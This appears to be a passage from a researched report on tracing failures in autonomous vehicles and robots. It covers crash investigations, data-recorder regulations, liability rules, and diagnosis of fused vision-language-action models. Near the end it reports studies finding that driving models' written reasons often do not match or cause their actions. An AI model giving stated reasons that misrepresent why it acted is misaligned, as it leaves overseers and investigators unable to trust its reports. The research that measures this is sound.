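Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), gives a much simpler account of the accident than Exponent does. It identifies the collision detection subsystem as the defective component in 950 driverless systems, and the remedy is an update to that subsystem. Cruise said that a car with the update would have stayed still in the October accident, and estimated that without it, a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles.

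The recall doesn't mention the wrong position or the map. This makes sense for a repair, because a city has many lane edges to label and other pedestrians will fall where the lidars can't see them. A collision detection system that keeps the car still when it's unsure what it hit could protect people from both kinds of error. But someone who read only the recall would think one module had failed, while Exponent describes a combination of several errors. In a post about the two reports, Cruise acknowledged the map error as a contributing factor but not a leading cause.

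The recall also covers only what the car does after a collision, so its update to collision detection couldn't solve problems in how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians in the road before a collision. NHTSA had opened a broader investigation into that behavior, citing two reported crashes and two public reports of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks.

### When the design itself is the problem

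*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the timelines from both reports and reaches a harsher conclusion. Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that the failure to find faults shows the limits of looking for them. The car had what safety engineers call functional insufficiencies, meaning the software did what its developers built it to do, but that wasn't enough to keep people safe.

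Koopman's main example is that the car lost track of a pedestrian just after a vehicle a few feet away had hit her, and then behaved as if she were no longer there. He argues that it should have assumed she was still close by and waited for a remote employee's permission before moving again. Remote staff connected within about five seconds of the impact, but by then the car was already dragging her.

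Koopman's objection is compatible with Exponent's finding that intermittent classification had no effect on the later movement. A steadier label would not have changed the decision, because the software as it existed made no use of that information. Koopman objects that the software should have used it.

Exponent and Koopman also interpret the same braking figure differently. Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided the pedestrian completely if it had requested braking at least 0.78 seconds before impact, the moment she landed in its lane. It concluded that the collision might have been unavoidable, and that a reasonable human driver probably couldn't have avoided it either. Koopman points out that a computer could in principle have reacted immediately and stopped in time. The car began braking about half a second after she landed.

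Koopman's version favors the computer because it assumes an instant reaction, which no real system can achieve. But Exponent acknowledges that braking a little late could have made the impact less severe, which matters more to an injured person than whether the car could have avoided the collision completely. Koopman objects that the standard keeps changing. Exponent compares the car with a human driver when the human would also have failed, but writes in its own report that an attentive driver wouldn't have driven on after the impact.

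Koopman also criticizes the Cruise car for accelerating from about 5.5 to 13.5 miles per hour while the pedestrian was crossing its own lane. The car accelerated because its software predicted that she would be gone before it arrived. The prediction was correct, so a log that compares predictions with outcomes would record the decision as a success. But California law requires drivers to slow down or take other precautions when approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk, and Koopman argues that accelerating left the car with less time to respond to a surprise.

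### Katy: driver or software?

On June 19, 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left the road in Katy and hit a house, killing a 76-year-old woman. The driver said the car was in self-driving mode. ABC News' *Driver in deadly Tesla crash pressed accelerator to 100% before hitting house* (2026) reports the NTSB's preliminary finding that he had engaged Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which drives the car while a person supervises, but then overrode it by pressing the accelerator to 100%. The car hit the house at more than 70 miles per hour, on a street with a speed limit of 30.

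ABC13 Houston's *Tesla driver manually overrode FSD, reached speeds of more than 70 mph* (2026) likewise emphasizes the override. The driver had engaged the feature, so the finding doesn't exactly contradict his statement, but it does rule out any suggestion that the software chose the speed. A record of whether the feature was engaged would have seemed to support him, and only the accelerator data revealed the override.

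These data distinguish a person's input from the software's, but only for the car's speed, and they don't show which module failed. They also don't explain why the car left the road, which depends partly on who or what was steering. The position of a pedal doesn't show what the driver meant to do, since someone who pressed the accelerator by mistake while trying to brake would leave the same record as someone who wanted to go faster.

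The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it released these findings in July 2026, and said every aspect of the crash was still under investigation. Texas authorities had arrested the driver for manslaughter, and he had not entered a plea.

### Firm findings and official causes

| | Tempe | San Francisco | Katy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator | NTSB | Exponent, hired by Cruise | NTSB, preliminary findings |
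| Main evidence | Classifications, predicted paths, planned actions, video of the operator | Object positions, camera video, wheel speeds, the software's internal states | Whether self-driving was engaged, accelerator position, speed |
| Firmest finding about a module | Prediction discarded earlier positions after each reclassification | Collision detection mistook a frontal impact for a side impact | None |
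| Stated cause | A distracted operator, with Uber's safety management contributing | No single cause for the accident; a wrong impact classification for the later movement | Not determined by July 2026 |

Investigators have been most certain about what a module produced and when. Having separate modules clearly helped, because investigators could read a classification or a predicted path directly from the data. Their findings are less certain when they depend on what would have happened if a module had behaved differently. Uber's rerun changed too much at once to isolate the effect of any one module, and the published analysis of the Cruise accident doesn't include reruns that correct one error at a time.

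The answer also depends on the investigator's purpose. The San Francisco police had to decide who had broken traffic laws, and they found the Nissan's driver "most at fault". Exponent looked for technical causes in the Cruise car, and for the recall, Cruise had to identify something it could repair. These answers are compatible, but each document on its own gives a very different idea of the accident.

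Macrae, who analyzed the Tempe crash from the public investigation reports, argues that technology is only one of five sources of risk in such systems. The others are structural, organizational, epistemic (what people know and don't know) and cultural. Under this scheme, the rule that discarded the woman's earlier positions is a technological problem. The decision to leave one person alone to watch the road for hours is an organizational problem, and it would have been dangerous with many other software errors too.

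The main argument for looking beyond the modules is that an organizational cause can explain a whole class of accidents, including ones that haven't happened yet. If Uber had repaired only its prediction rule, catching the next unexpected failure would still have depended on a single operator who might not be watching.

Organizational causes are harder to test than software faults. An investigator can correct a classification and rerun the software, but can't test whether a better safety culture at Uber would have prevented the crash. Almost any company looks careless after a death, so a finding about culture needs specific evidence. The NTSB had such evidence at Tempe, such as Uber's failure to regularly review its recordings of operators and its decision to remove the second operator.

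There is much less public evidence about Cruise's safety management, because Exponent and Quinn Emanuel both excluded the subject from their reviews. Koopman addresses part of it, arguing that Cruise removed human safety drivers from its cars too early and that someone in the car could have stopped it from dragging the pedestrian. He also suggests that criticism of robotaxis for blocking traffic may have encouraged Cruise to design cars that pull over quickly after a crash. That would explain why the car moved so soon, but it's his inference, and neither report examined the design decisions closely enough to confirm it.

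## What do the logs leave out, and who gets to read them?

The findings about Tempe and San Francisco depend on unusually detailed records. Many times a second, Uber and Cruise stored what their software detected, predicted and planned, and investigators could use the data because the companies provided it. Few modular systems have to keep such records, and the company that built a system usually controls who can read its logs.

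### Seven things a record needs

| Item in the record | Question that has no answer without it |
|---|---|
| Each module's output | Which module was the first to go wrong? |
| Each module's input | Did the module make the mistake or receive it? |
| Software and model versions, with settings | Does a rerun test the same system that failed? |
| Synchronized clocks | Which of two events came first, and how long before the other? |
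| Human approvals | Did a person choose this output, confirm it, or never see it? |
| Raw sensor data | Was the output wrong about the world, and what would a corrected module have done? |
| Protection against alteration | Is this what the system recorded at the time? |

Missing inputs can shift blame to the wrong party. Krishnan and Ting's log holds enough for an investigator to check the parser, but the operator speaks the command, and software has to turn the speech into text before the parser reads it. If that software misses the word "red" and the log keeps only the text, the record will show that the operator asked for "the sedan", and only a sound recording could correct it.

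Versions matter when investigators rerun a command. If the parser runs in the cloud, the provider may replace the model between the flight and the investigation. An investigator who then reruns the command and gets "the red sedan" might clear the parser after testing a different model from the one used during the flight.

The phone and the drone have separate clocks. In the earlier handoff example, the operator took three seconds to accept a box, and by then another car was in the sedan's place. To recognize this, an investigator has to compare the times of the paused frame, the tap and the first tracked frame. If the clocks differ by a second, the sedan's position is uncertain by about 14 meters, enough for a different car to be in the box.

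Only the raw sensor data can show whether a valid-looking output was true. The grounder's record of a red car with a confidence of 0.8 could describe the sedan or a hatchback, and nobody can tell which without the video frame. The replacement test also requires the frame.

Software can make edits to a log detectable by adding to each entry a short code computed from the entry before it. If someone edits an old entry, the codes that follow no longer match. The log's owner could still recompute all of them, so this protects the record only if someone outside the company holds a copy of the latest code.

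The drone's log also disappears from the phone after 30 days by default, and an injured bystander might not have found a lawyer by then.

### What the UN rules require

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping, in which a car drives itself within its lane on certain highways at up to 130 kilometers an hour. It has been in force since January 2021, according to the treaty records of the United Nations. Each car must carry a "data storage system for automated driving", a recorder that makes an entry when any event on a fixed list occurs. The list includes:

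- the driver switching the system on or off, or overriding it by steering, braking or accelerating;
- the system asking the driver to take over;
- the start and end of an emergency maneuver;
- a detected collision;
- a severe failure of the system or the vehicle.

Each entry gives the event, the reason, if any, and the date and time to within one second. If several entries have the same time, the record must show their order. An investigator must also be able to identify the software version. The data must survive a crash of specified severity, and the recorder needs protection against tampering.

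The regulation therefore covers versions, tampering and some human actions, but it doesn't require recording module inputs, module outputs or raw sensor data. Suppose a car loses track of a motorcycle ahead, finds it again too late, brakes hard and hits it. The recorder would show that the system was on, that an emergency maneuver began and that a collision followed. It would show the same events if the tracker had worked correctly and the planner had braked too late.

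Even when a log entry gives "system failure" as the reason for asking the driver to take over, it doesn't have to identify the component that failed. If a component misfires without the system detecting it, the log contains no such entry.

The amount of data is tiny. According to a footnote in the regulation, 2,500 timestamps cover roughly six months of use. A tracker that issues one record per video frame, at 30 frames a second, would produce that many records in under a minute and a half.

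In 2022, the UN's working party on automated vehicles agreed that these recorders were mainly for monitoring overall safety and identifying when the automated system was in control, not for tracing failures to a module. It accepted liability as a secondary use of the data. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), a page on a website that tracks vehicle rules, reproduces the meeting report.

A broader regulation, number 185, would cover automated driving systems in general, including robotaxis. UN News (2026) reported in June that the new rules require a recorder whose safety-relevant data is available for oversight. The regulation is not yet in force, and in a notice issued on July 30, the United Nations (2026) gave the treaty's parties six months to object. Unless more than one-fifth of them object, the regulation will count as adopted and take effect at once.

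The new recorders would store more than events. GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document* summarizes separate UN guidance, which recommends continuous data on the vehicle's motion and its sensors around triggers such as collisions. The drafting group approved definitions for "detected objects" in February 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Event Data Recorders/Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving* (2026). A perception module outputs a list of detected objects, so investigators may be able to check what it passed to the rest of the system. An April correction to the draft, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), required camera images from 7 seconds before a trigger to 7 seconds after it. The drafters amended the recording specifications again in June (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026), so details may have changed.

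At Tempe, seven seconds of images and detected objects would have covered the whole sequence, which began 5.6 seconds before impact. Investigators could have seen the software switch its classification of the woman between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle". To learn that the prediction module treated her as stationary, they would also have needed the predicted paths. The summaries of the new rules don't mention predicted paths or plans. Without that data, an investigator couldn't tell a prediction error from a planner that failed to use a correct prediction.

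In San Francisco, the same window would have started slightly too late. Koopman's timeline has the pedestrian entering the crosswalk 7.9 seconds before the Cruise car hit her. The car predicted 0.2 seconds later that she would cross its lane, and it kept accelerating. A record triggered by the impact would have begun after the car had made that decision and ended 1.8 seconds before the car finally came to rest.

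Japan has proposed going further by exploring explainability as a basis for finding root causes, possibly through amendments to Regulation 185, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

### China and the EU

China's standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *GB 44497-2024* (2024), took effect on January 1, 2026 for new vehicle models applying for approval. It allows two types of recorder. A Type I recorder stores data when certain events occur, including collisions and requests by the automated system for braking harder than 5 meters per second squared. A Type II recorder also stores data continuously while the system is on. Passenger cars and light vans may use either type, but buses and heavier trucks need Type II.

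The difference matters for near misses. Uber's software never sent a hard braking command at Tempe, so if the car had narrowly missed the woman, neither of those two Type I triggers would have preserved the sequence. A Type II recorder doesn't depend on the software detecting danger.

The free English preview of the standard omits the data-element tables, which determine whether a recorder must keep each module's output. A separate mandatory safety standard for highly automated vehicles will take effect in July 2027, according to AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China issues mandatory safety standard*. AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China drafts mandatory safety standards for autonomous driving systems* reported that its draft also required data recording.

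Article 12 of the EU's AI Act applies to "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring or as safety components of certain products. Throughout its lifetime, such a system must be able to automatically record events that help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. Except for remote biometric identification, the article doesn't list what to record, so a developer could arguably comply with a log that contains no module outputs. Other articles require companies to keep the logs for at least six months. The EU has postponed the high-risk duties until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Article 12 doesn't apply directly to cars, which have their own approval rules.

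| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | What the system must record | Module outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157 | In force | Listed events | Not required |
| UN Regulation 185 | Awaiting possible objections until the end of January 2027 | Events, and data around triggers, with camera images in the April draft | Probably detected objects |
| China's GB 44497 | In force for new models | Data around triggers, or continuous data for Type II | Depends on the data-element tables |
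| EU AI Act, Article 12 | High-risk duties postponed | Events relevant to risk and monitoring | Not specified |

### The ethical black box

Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, in *Robot Accident Investigation*, propose a much fuller recorder for robots that work among people. They call it an "ethical black box" because they think it would be unethical for a robot not to have one. Like an aircraft's flight recorder, it would sit in a rugged unit, stamp each record with the date and time, and overwrite the oldest data when full.

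For Pepper, a humanoid robot with 25 sensors and 20 motors, the box would record sampled camera images, sound, touches on the screen, motor commands, joint positions, speech, battery level, network status and the robot's location. It would also store the high-level decisions of the robot's AI. Ideally, it would keep both the raw sound of a spoken command and the speech recognizer's text, so that an investigator could check whether the recognizer dropped the missing word "red".

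In a fictional accident used to illustrate the box, Rose, an elderly woman with an assistance robot, falls from a chair in her kitchen, and the robot doesn't call for help. The box shows that the robot kept losing its connection to the home's central hub and that its cameras and navigation sensors were producing bad data, but it has no entry for the fall.

The investigators then use why-because analysis, a method that links each event to the conditions that produced it. They test each link by asking whether the effect would still have happened without the cause, much as in the replacement test. The resulting graph treats the fall and the missing alarm as two separate accidents. The robot had four ways to learn that Rose needed help, and all of them failed:

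- It was too far away to hear her.
- Its own sensors were damaged.
- It couldn't receive data from the sensors around the home.
- She wasn't wearing her alarm bracelet, which also depended on the hub.

Even if the robot had heard her or detected the fall itself, it couldn't have raised the alarm without the hub. The investigators' main recommendation is therefore a backup connection rather than a better fall detector, although someone looking for a faulty module would probably have started with the detector.

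The example also shows the limits of a recorder. The box held the bad sensor data, but the investigators learned the likely reason for it from an interview with the cleaner, who had wiped the whole robot with disinfectant. The missing entry for the fall alone could mean either that the detector misfired or that it had no usable data. The investigators could distinguish between the two because the box had also stored the connection status and the sensor readings.

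This example demonstrates the box but doesn't test it, because Winfield and colleagues invented both the accident and the recording, so the clues were certain to be there. They planned to stage three mock accidents with real robots, one in assisted living, one with an educational toy and one with an autonomous vehicle. Volunteers would play the victims, witnesses and investigators. These trials could show whether people who don't know the cause can find it with the box, and how often they would fail without it. The chapter describes the plan but reports no results.

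Other proposals concern the format of the data. IEEE 7001, the transparency standard with a separate level for accident investigators, is voluntary unless a law or contract refers to it. A related standard from IEEE (2023) defines data elements for recorders in highly automated vehicles. A group at the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, wanted driving software to report its "world model", or picture of its surroundings, in a common format (Balcombe, 2021). Outsiders could then read this data without the manufacturer's tools.

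However, the group aimed to judge driving behavior, and its specification (ITU, 2022) focuses on the system's outputs and outcomes. A shared world model could show that a car had recorded a pedestrian in the wrong position, but it wouldn't show which sensor or module caused the error or what the planner did with the information.

### Who holds the data

Regulation 157 requires manufacturers to make the recorder readable through the car's standard diagnostic port and to provide instructions, but it leaves who may read it to national law. UN guidance for the newer recorders similarly calls for an interface that follows a publicly available standard, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*. Drivers could also see when the system had been on or off, with limits on access to the exact times.

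These provisions cover only the required data. The richer records are usually in a company's own format and sometimes only on its servers. At Tempe, the NTSB relied on a data summary and a playback from Uber. Winfield and colleagues expect people investigating robot accidents to need the same kind of help. They would include one of the manufacturer's senior engineers in the team, balanced by an independent lead investigator and independent experts. No investigation agency exists for home robots, so the family of someone like Rose would depend on the manufacturer's goodwill.

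Koopman notes that Cruise redacted details from the technical analysis it had commissioned, including the direction the pedestrian was moving when the Nissan hit her. An outside engineer would want this to judge whether the Cruise car could have predicted where she would land.

A short extract can hide as much as redaction. Within seconds of the impact, the Cruise car sent its remote staff a three-second video that showed the collision but not the dragging that followed. The staff learned of the dragging almost immediately from live video and sound, but Cruise's crisis team had to work it out for itself early the next morning. The company didn't volunteer this information to regulators.

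Tesla has disclosed less about two fatal crashes in October 2025. In both, a Model 3 stopped in a live freeway lane, one in Florida and one in Arizona. Other vehicles struck the cars, and both drivers died. According to *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026), Tesla confirmed in its reports to the US regulator that a driver assistance system was engaged and that each car was stopped. It redacted the description of the crash, the software version and the operating area as confidential business information.

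The public therefore knows the state of the system but not why the cars stopped. Perception might have reported an obstacle that wasn't there, or the software might have stopped because a driver had become unresponsive. The redacted description might have helped distinguish these cases, and the redacted software version would have shown whether both cars were running the same code. The regulator presumably has the full reports, so the redactions mainly prevent outside experts from checking its conclusions. Popa also reports that the Dutch regulator, which approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) in April 2026, sealed its safety review at Tesla's request.

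The maker of a module can also lack access to the logs. The Next Web reported in June 2026 that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what role, if any, the company's Claude model had in a strike on a school in Minab, Iran. A customer that builds a supplier's model into a larger system may hold the only record of what the model received and produced. The supplier then can't show that the model worked or find out whether it needs repair.

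### Claims against component makers

The EU's 2024 product liability directive gives injured people a way to obtain such records. It counts software as a product and covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. Older products remain under the 1985 rules.

Under the directive, the manufacturer of a defective product is liable for the harm it causes. The maker of a component is also liable if a defect in the component made the whole product defective, provided the manufacturer had control over the component's integration. When both are liable, the injured person can claim the full amount from either. Someone hit by a drone therefore wouldn't need to prove whether the tracker or the planner failed, as long as the drone as a whole was defective. The companies would then argue over how to split the compensation, and a measure like Aryan and colleagues' could help them.

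A component maker is not liable for a defect caused by the design of the larger product or by instructions from that product's manufacturer. If a tracker works as ordered but the drone's maker passes it an outdated box, the drone's maker should be liable. The tracker's supplier would have to prove this, which would require a record of the tracker's inputs.

A claimant who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask a court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and can take steps to protect trade secrets. It can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an easily understood form, which matters when the log consists of thousands of coordinates. If the defendant doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.

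The court also presumes a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The defendant can rebut either presumption.

Disclosure applies only to evidence the defendant has, so the directive doesn't require anyone to record module outputs. It could still encourage logging, because a manufacturer can use good logs to rebut a presumption or show that a supplier's module was at fault. But a manufacturer that expects its logs to reveal its own mistakes might prefer to keep fewer of them, and rules that require it to log only events allow this.

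### The case against fuller logs

Privacy is the most serious objection, because the data most useful for a rerun is also the most intrusive. A drone's video shows people who never agreed to be filmed, and a home robot's microphones record private conversations. Some vehicle rules deliberately keep identifying information out of the recorded data. UN Regulation 160 on crash recorders, available on EUR-Lex, excludes the vehicle's identification number, its location, the date and time, and information about the driver.

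Removing such details doesn't always harm attribution. If national law requires it, Regulation 157 allows the recorder to replace the date and time with the interval between each event and the moment that triggered the crash recorder. An investigator can still work out the order of events. Images and sound are harder to make anonymous, since blurring a pedestrian would also change the detector's input in a rerun. Keeping only short recordings around an incident and strictly limiting access reduce the harm to privacy but don't remove it.

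Storing logs also costs money, and car suppliers have objected to the new UN requirements for that reason. CLEPA, their European association, warned in *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026) that excessive or non-essential data retention could raise cloud storage costs.

This is a better argument against storing raw sensor data than against storing module outputs. Suppose each of the drone's tracking records takes 100 bytes. At 30 records a second, an hour of records would take about 11 megabytes, while an hour of compressed video at 5 megabits a second would take over 2 gigabytes. Keeping every tracking box would therefore take little storage, and it would show when the tracker slid onto another car, which Krishnan and Ting's log does not. Some module outputs are much larger, such as a car's detailed three-dimensional map of its surroundings.

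Companies also say that detailed records would expose trade secrets. A competitor could learn a lot from a planner's rejected plans or a parser's full prompt. But that risk is a reason to restrict who sees the data, not to leave it unrecorded, because a court or safety agency can examine confidential material without publishing it. The risk is also small for a software version number.

Using records to assign blame can also make it harder to learn from failures. Winfield and colleagues point out that in aviation, investigators may use information from major accident investigations only to improve safety, not to punish individuals or pursue legal claims. This is meant to help people speak more openly. The liability directive makes a manufacturer's records available for claims, which helps injured people but could make engineers more guarded about what they write down. This is less of a problem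 for automatic recordings than for interviews, provided that what the recorder stores is set by a rule and not by the manufacturer.

A reasonable compromise would be to keep module outputs for months and raw sensor data only around incidents. That works when an event such as a collision or hard braking triggers the recorder. When a drone's tracker switches from one red car to a similar one, no such event occurs. Unless the operator notices and taps "something is wrong" in time, the video showing which car the tracker was following will be overwritten.

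## Is attribution lost when the modules are fused into one network?

Krishnan and Ting's argument for separate layers depends on the assumption that a fused model would hide whether language, vision or placement had failed. Researchers have now studied enough failures of fused models, mostly in robot arms and cars, to test this assumption.

### From images to motor commands

Most of these models are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. One example is π0.5-DROID, a version of the general model π0.5 trained further on 350 hours of robot-arm demonstrations. At each step it takes images from a camera on the robot's wrist and a second camera, plus the current positions of the joints and gripper. It outputs a block of 15 actions, each with joint speeds and a command to open or close the gripper.

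Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, describe what happens inside π0.5. An image encoder converts the pictures into lists of numbers, and a language model combines these with the words of the instruction. A smaller network, the action expert, uses the result to produce movements. In training, the action expert receives a blend of random noise *x*₀ and a demonstrated block of actions *x*₁:

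*x*ₜ = (1 − *t*)*x*₀ + *t* *x*₁, with *t* between 0 and 1.

The action expert learns to predict *x*₁ − *x*₀, the direction from the noise to the right actions. When the robot is working, the action expert starts from fresh noise and moves in the predicted direction until it has a usable block of actions.

TiPToP, the modular robot arm built by Shen and colleagues, produces intermediate outputs that a person can check. For "serve peanut butter crackers on each tray", its modules pass on a map of distances, a labeled box around each object, possible grasps, and a goal in the form On(crackers, tray). π0.5-DROID outputs only the actions, and π0.5 has no dedicated module for grounding. Its language model and action expert are still distinct parts, and Wulff and Cangelosi call the architecture modular. But the numbers that pass between these parts have no field for "which object", so a person can't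 directly read from them which crackers the robot is reaching for.

### What a fused model gains

Shen and colleagues argue that a team can trace failures to a component in a modular system, but that this is difficult with an end-to-end policy. They also compared the performance of TiPToP and π0.5-DROID in 28 scenes.

| Type of task | TiPToP successes | π0.5-DROID successes |
|---|---|---|
| Simple (move one object, nothing else on the table) | 22 of 40 | 27 of 40 |
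| Distractors (irrelevant objects nearby) | 27 of 45 | 12 of 45 |
| Semantic (such as "pick up the largest toy") | 26 of 40 | 10 of 40 |
| Multi-step | 23 of 40 | 6 of 40 |
| Total | 98 of 165 | 55 of 165 |

TiPToP's lead over π0.5-DROID was smaller when an outside team ran the tests. That team tested 15 of the scenes on its own robot, where TiPToP succeeded in 42 of 75 trials and π0.5-DROID in 27. In the eight scenes that TiPToP's developers tested on their robot, TiPToP succeeded in 28 of 40 trials and π0.5-DROID in 9. The scenes differed, so the larger lead doesn't show that the developers favored their own system.

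TiPToP did worst where its modules passed on too little information. It outlined bananas too thickly, so it failed all ten simulated attempts to put one in a bin, while π0.5-DROID succeeded in nine. It also did poorly because it couldn't retry a slipped grasp. It moved a set of red cubes to a plate in one of five trials, while π0.5-DROID did so in all five.

The banana example illustrates the main design argument for fused models. In a modular system, someone has chosen the format in which modules pass information to each other, and later modules never receive information that doesn't fit. New skills may also need new formats. Teaching TiPToP to wipe a whiteboard took less than a day, but the developers had to write two new terms for describing goals, a new planning operation and a new controller. A fused model doesn't need this vocabulary, but it does need demonstrations.

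With enough of the right demonstrations, a fused model can also perform better than a modular one. On MolmoSpaces, a large simulated benchmark, the modular system TiPToP succeeded in 46.1% of attempts and the fused model π0.5-DROID in 13.6%. The best fused model trained without data from the benchmark's simulators reached 41.3%, while MolmoBot, a fused model trained with such data, reached 60.1%. A team might have good reason to choose a fused model, and would need to know how much of its ability to diagnose failures it would lose.

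### Diagnosing a robot from its behavior

People can sort a fused model's failures by watching what the robot does. *APT* (2026) describes a test in which π0.5 had to carry out several tasks in a row and failed all 20 trials. The researchers attributed every failure to language. In 12 trials the robot did the wrong task or switched tasks at the wrong time, and in 8 it mishandled the instructed target within a task.

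Labels such as "perception failure" seem to offer the diagnosis that fused models are supposed to rule out, but they depend partly on how each paper defines them. *What Can One Sentence Fix?* (2026) counts it as a "perception failure" when a robot asked for the milk takes a can. If the instruction identifies the object by its relative position and the robot takes the wrong one, the paper counts this as misunderstanding the task. *APT* would apparently count both as language failures. The robot's movement alone doesn't show whether it misread the word or misidentified the object.

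Other researchers are careful not to overstate what their failure labels show. *PACE-Bench* (2026) assigns failures of three VLAs to the stage that the robot didn't complete, such as grasping or placing. It leaves 27 of 155 failures unclassified and describes its labels as behavioral, not as a full account of causes. *Mind2Act World* (2026) assigns each failure to the first error from which the robot couldn't recover, whether in reasoning, action or the combination of the two, but states that this "is not a causal test".

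Changing the scene or the instruction gives stronger evidence. In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026), researchers moved an object after a robot had chosen it by mistake, and the robot followed it to its new position, so it was still using its camera images to guide the movement even though it had the wrong target. In separate tests, altered instructions made the robot perform other tasks it had been trained on, though not the ones requested. These results suggest that the instructions triggered a learned behavior, but not the right one. The researchers caution that training could still have changed how the model represents images.

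Some causes leave no trace that an observer could use. *Which Hand Was Late?* (2026) studies a two-handed robot that uses a tool. If the tool hand is late, no passive sensor shows whether the push was also too weak. Even without this information, a simple strategy worked well. It corrected the timing first and, if that failed, corrected both the timing and the force. Within two attempts, it repaired as many failures as a strategy that was given the true cause.

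### Models that judge other robots

A second AI model can also examine the evidence. In *Guardian*, Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025) trained a vision-language model to check planning and execution separately. To check a plan, the model takes the instruction, the written plan and a picture of the starting scene. To check execution, it takes a description of one step and pictures from before and after that step. The researchers made most of the training failures by altering successful demonstrations, for example by deleting a step from the plan.

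On one set of real-robot examples, half of them failures, Guardian classified 89% of plans and 77% of executions correctly. On another, it was correct on 70% of plans and 86% of executions, though that set included only 30 plans.

Guardian can separate the two kinds of error because it receives a written plan. Pacaud and colleagues used it with a modular robot whose language model writes the plan. π0.5-DROID provides no plan, so someone would have to write the steps by hand, and Guardian could then check only whether the robot had completed them.

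In undisturbed trials of three real tasks, the modular robot succeeded 34 times out of 60 without Guardian and 44 times when Guardian checked each step and allowed retries. When people moved or swapped objects during the task, Guardian raised successes from 9 to 38 out of 60. A checker built on the same underlying model but not trained on failures reduced successes in undisturbed trials to 28, so checking with poor diagnoses can be worse than not checking.

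In *I-FailSense*, Grislain, Rahimi and colleagues (2025) developed a method that needs no plan. They paired recordings of successful robots with the wrong instructions, such as a robot lifting a red block with "lift the blue block", and trained a model to detect the mismatch. It was right in about 90% of simulated cases and 74% of real ones. A larger general-purpose model without this training did slightly better on the real cases, at 75%. When Pacaud and colleagues tried the released version of I-FailSense on their real-robot tests, its accuracy ranged from 43% to 67%.

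I-FailSense outputs only "success" or "failure". If a robot lifts the wrong block, the output is the same whether the robot misread the word "blue" or misidentified the block's color.

### When the description and the action disagree

Many fused models can also produce text, so an easier approach may be to ask the model what is in front of it. *VLAN* (Hu, Zheng et al., 2026) tested seven general vision-language models on planning routes around obstacles for a simulated drone and a four-legged robot. For each route, it recorded whether the model correctly named the type of obstacle and whether its predicted movements reached the goal without a collision. The table gives the percentage of routes with each outcome for four of the models.

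| Model | Right name, success | Wrong name, success | Right name, failure | Wrong name, failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 4.8 | 8.5 | 23.3 | 63.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 28.9 | 33.2 | 16.4 | 21.4 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 26.5 | 37.6 | 12.3 | 23.6 |
| Idefics3-8B | 14.9 | 40.4 | 10.4 | 34.2 |

Hu and colleagues treat all four columns as categories of outcome, not of cause. They reject reading the "right name, failure" column as planning failures, because a model might name a barrier correctly and still misjudge where it is. One of the paper's captions, however, calls this outcome "pure planning failure". They also say that the last column, a wrong name followed by a failed route, doesn't establish how much of the failure came from perception.

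In the same results, the success of a route seems to have had little to do with whether the model named the obstacle correctly. Qwen3-VL-8B's routes succeeded 64% of the time when it named the obstacle correctly and 61% of the time when it didn't. The gap was at most seven percentage points for all seven models. A model can steer around an object without identifying it, so a wrong name is poor evidence that perception caused a failure.

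Some driving models go further and write out a reason before they act, such as "Stop to yield to the pedestrian in the crosswalk". If the car then stops, the reason looks like an explanation, but the model might have stopped anyway. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested this by editing the reasons of four driving models and recomputing the path with the same camera images. One edit changed "nudge left" to "nudge right", for example. Because any change of wording might affect the path slightly, they also paraphrased each reason without changing its meaning, and calculated:

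effect of meaning = change in path after the edit − change in path after the paraphrase.

The effects were small compared with the effect of blanking the cameras, but that is a drastic change, so smaller effects could still matter on the road. Still, the result means that an investigator can't treat the stated reason as a record of why the car moved. In ORION, one of the four models, the planner receives a separate internal summary instead of the written text.

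*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) found a similar disconnect by comparing models. It tested 13 models on which objects in a scene affected the car and what would happen if the scene changed. The best model answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, and accuracy on them did not correlate significantly with accuracy in predicting the car's path.

Written reasons sometimes seem to affect actions. *In-Context VLA* (2026) describes a robot model that often wrote a fluent but wrong rationale, which misdirected its movements. That conclusion comes from sorting failures by hand, which is weaker evidence than an experiment that edits the text would give. Training can also make reasons and actions agree more often, though agreement doesn't show that the reason caused the action. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026), such training increased the error in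 a driving model's predicted path by only about 5%.

Other readable outputs have the same weakness. Suppose designers gave a fused drone an extra output that drew a box around the car it was supposed to follow. The same network would produce the box and the flight commands, but possibly through different branches, so the box could be on the red sedan while the drone followed a white one. In Krishnan and Ting's drone, the planner gets the car's location only from the grounder, so the grounder's output must affect the flight. An engineer could test whether the box affects the fused drone's flight by altering the internal numbers that produce the box and checking whether the flight path changes.

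### Looking inside the network

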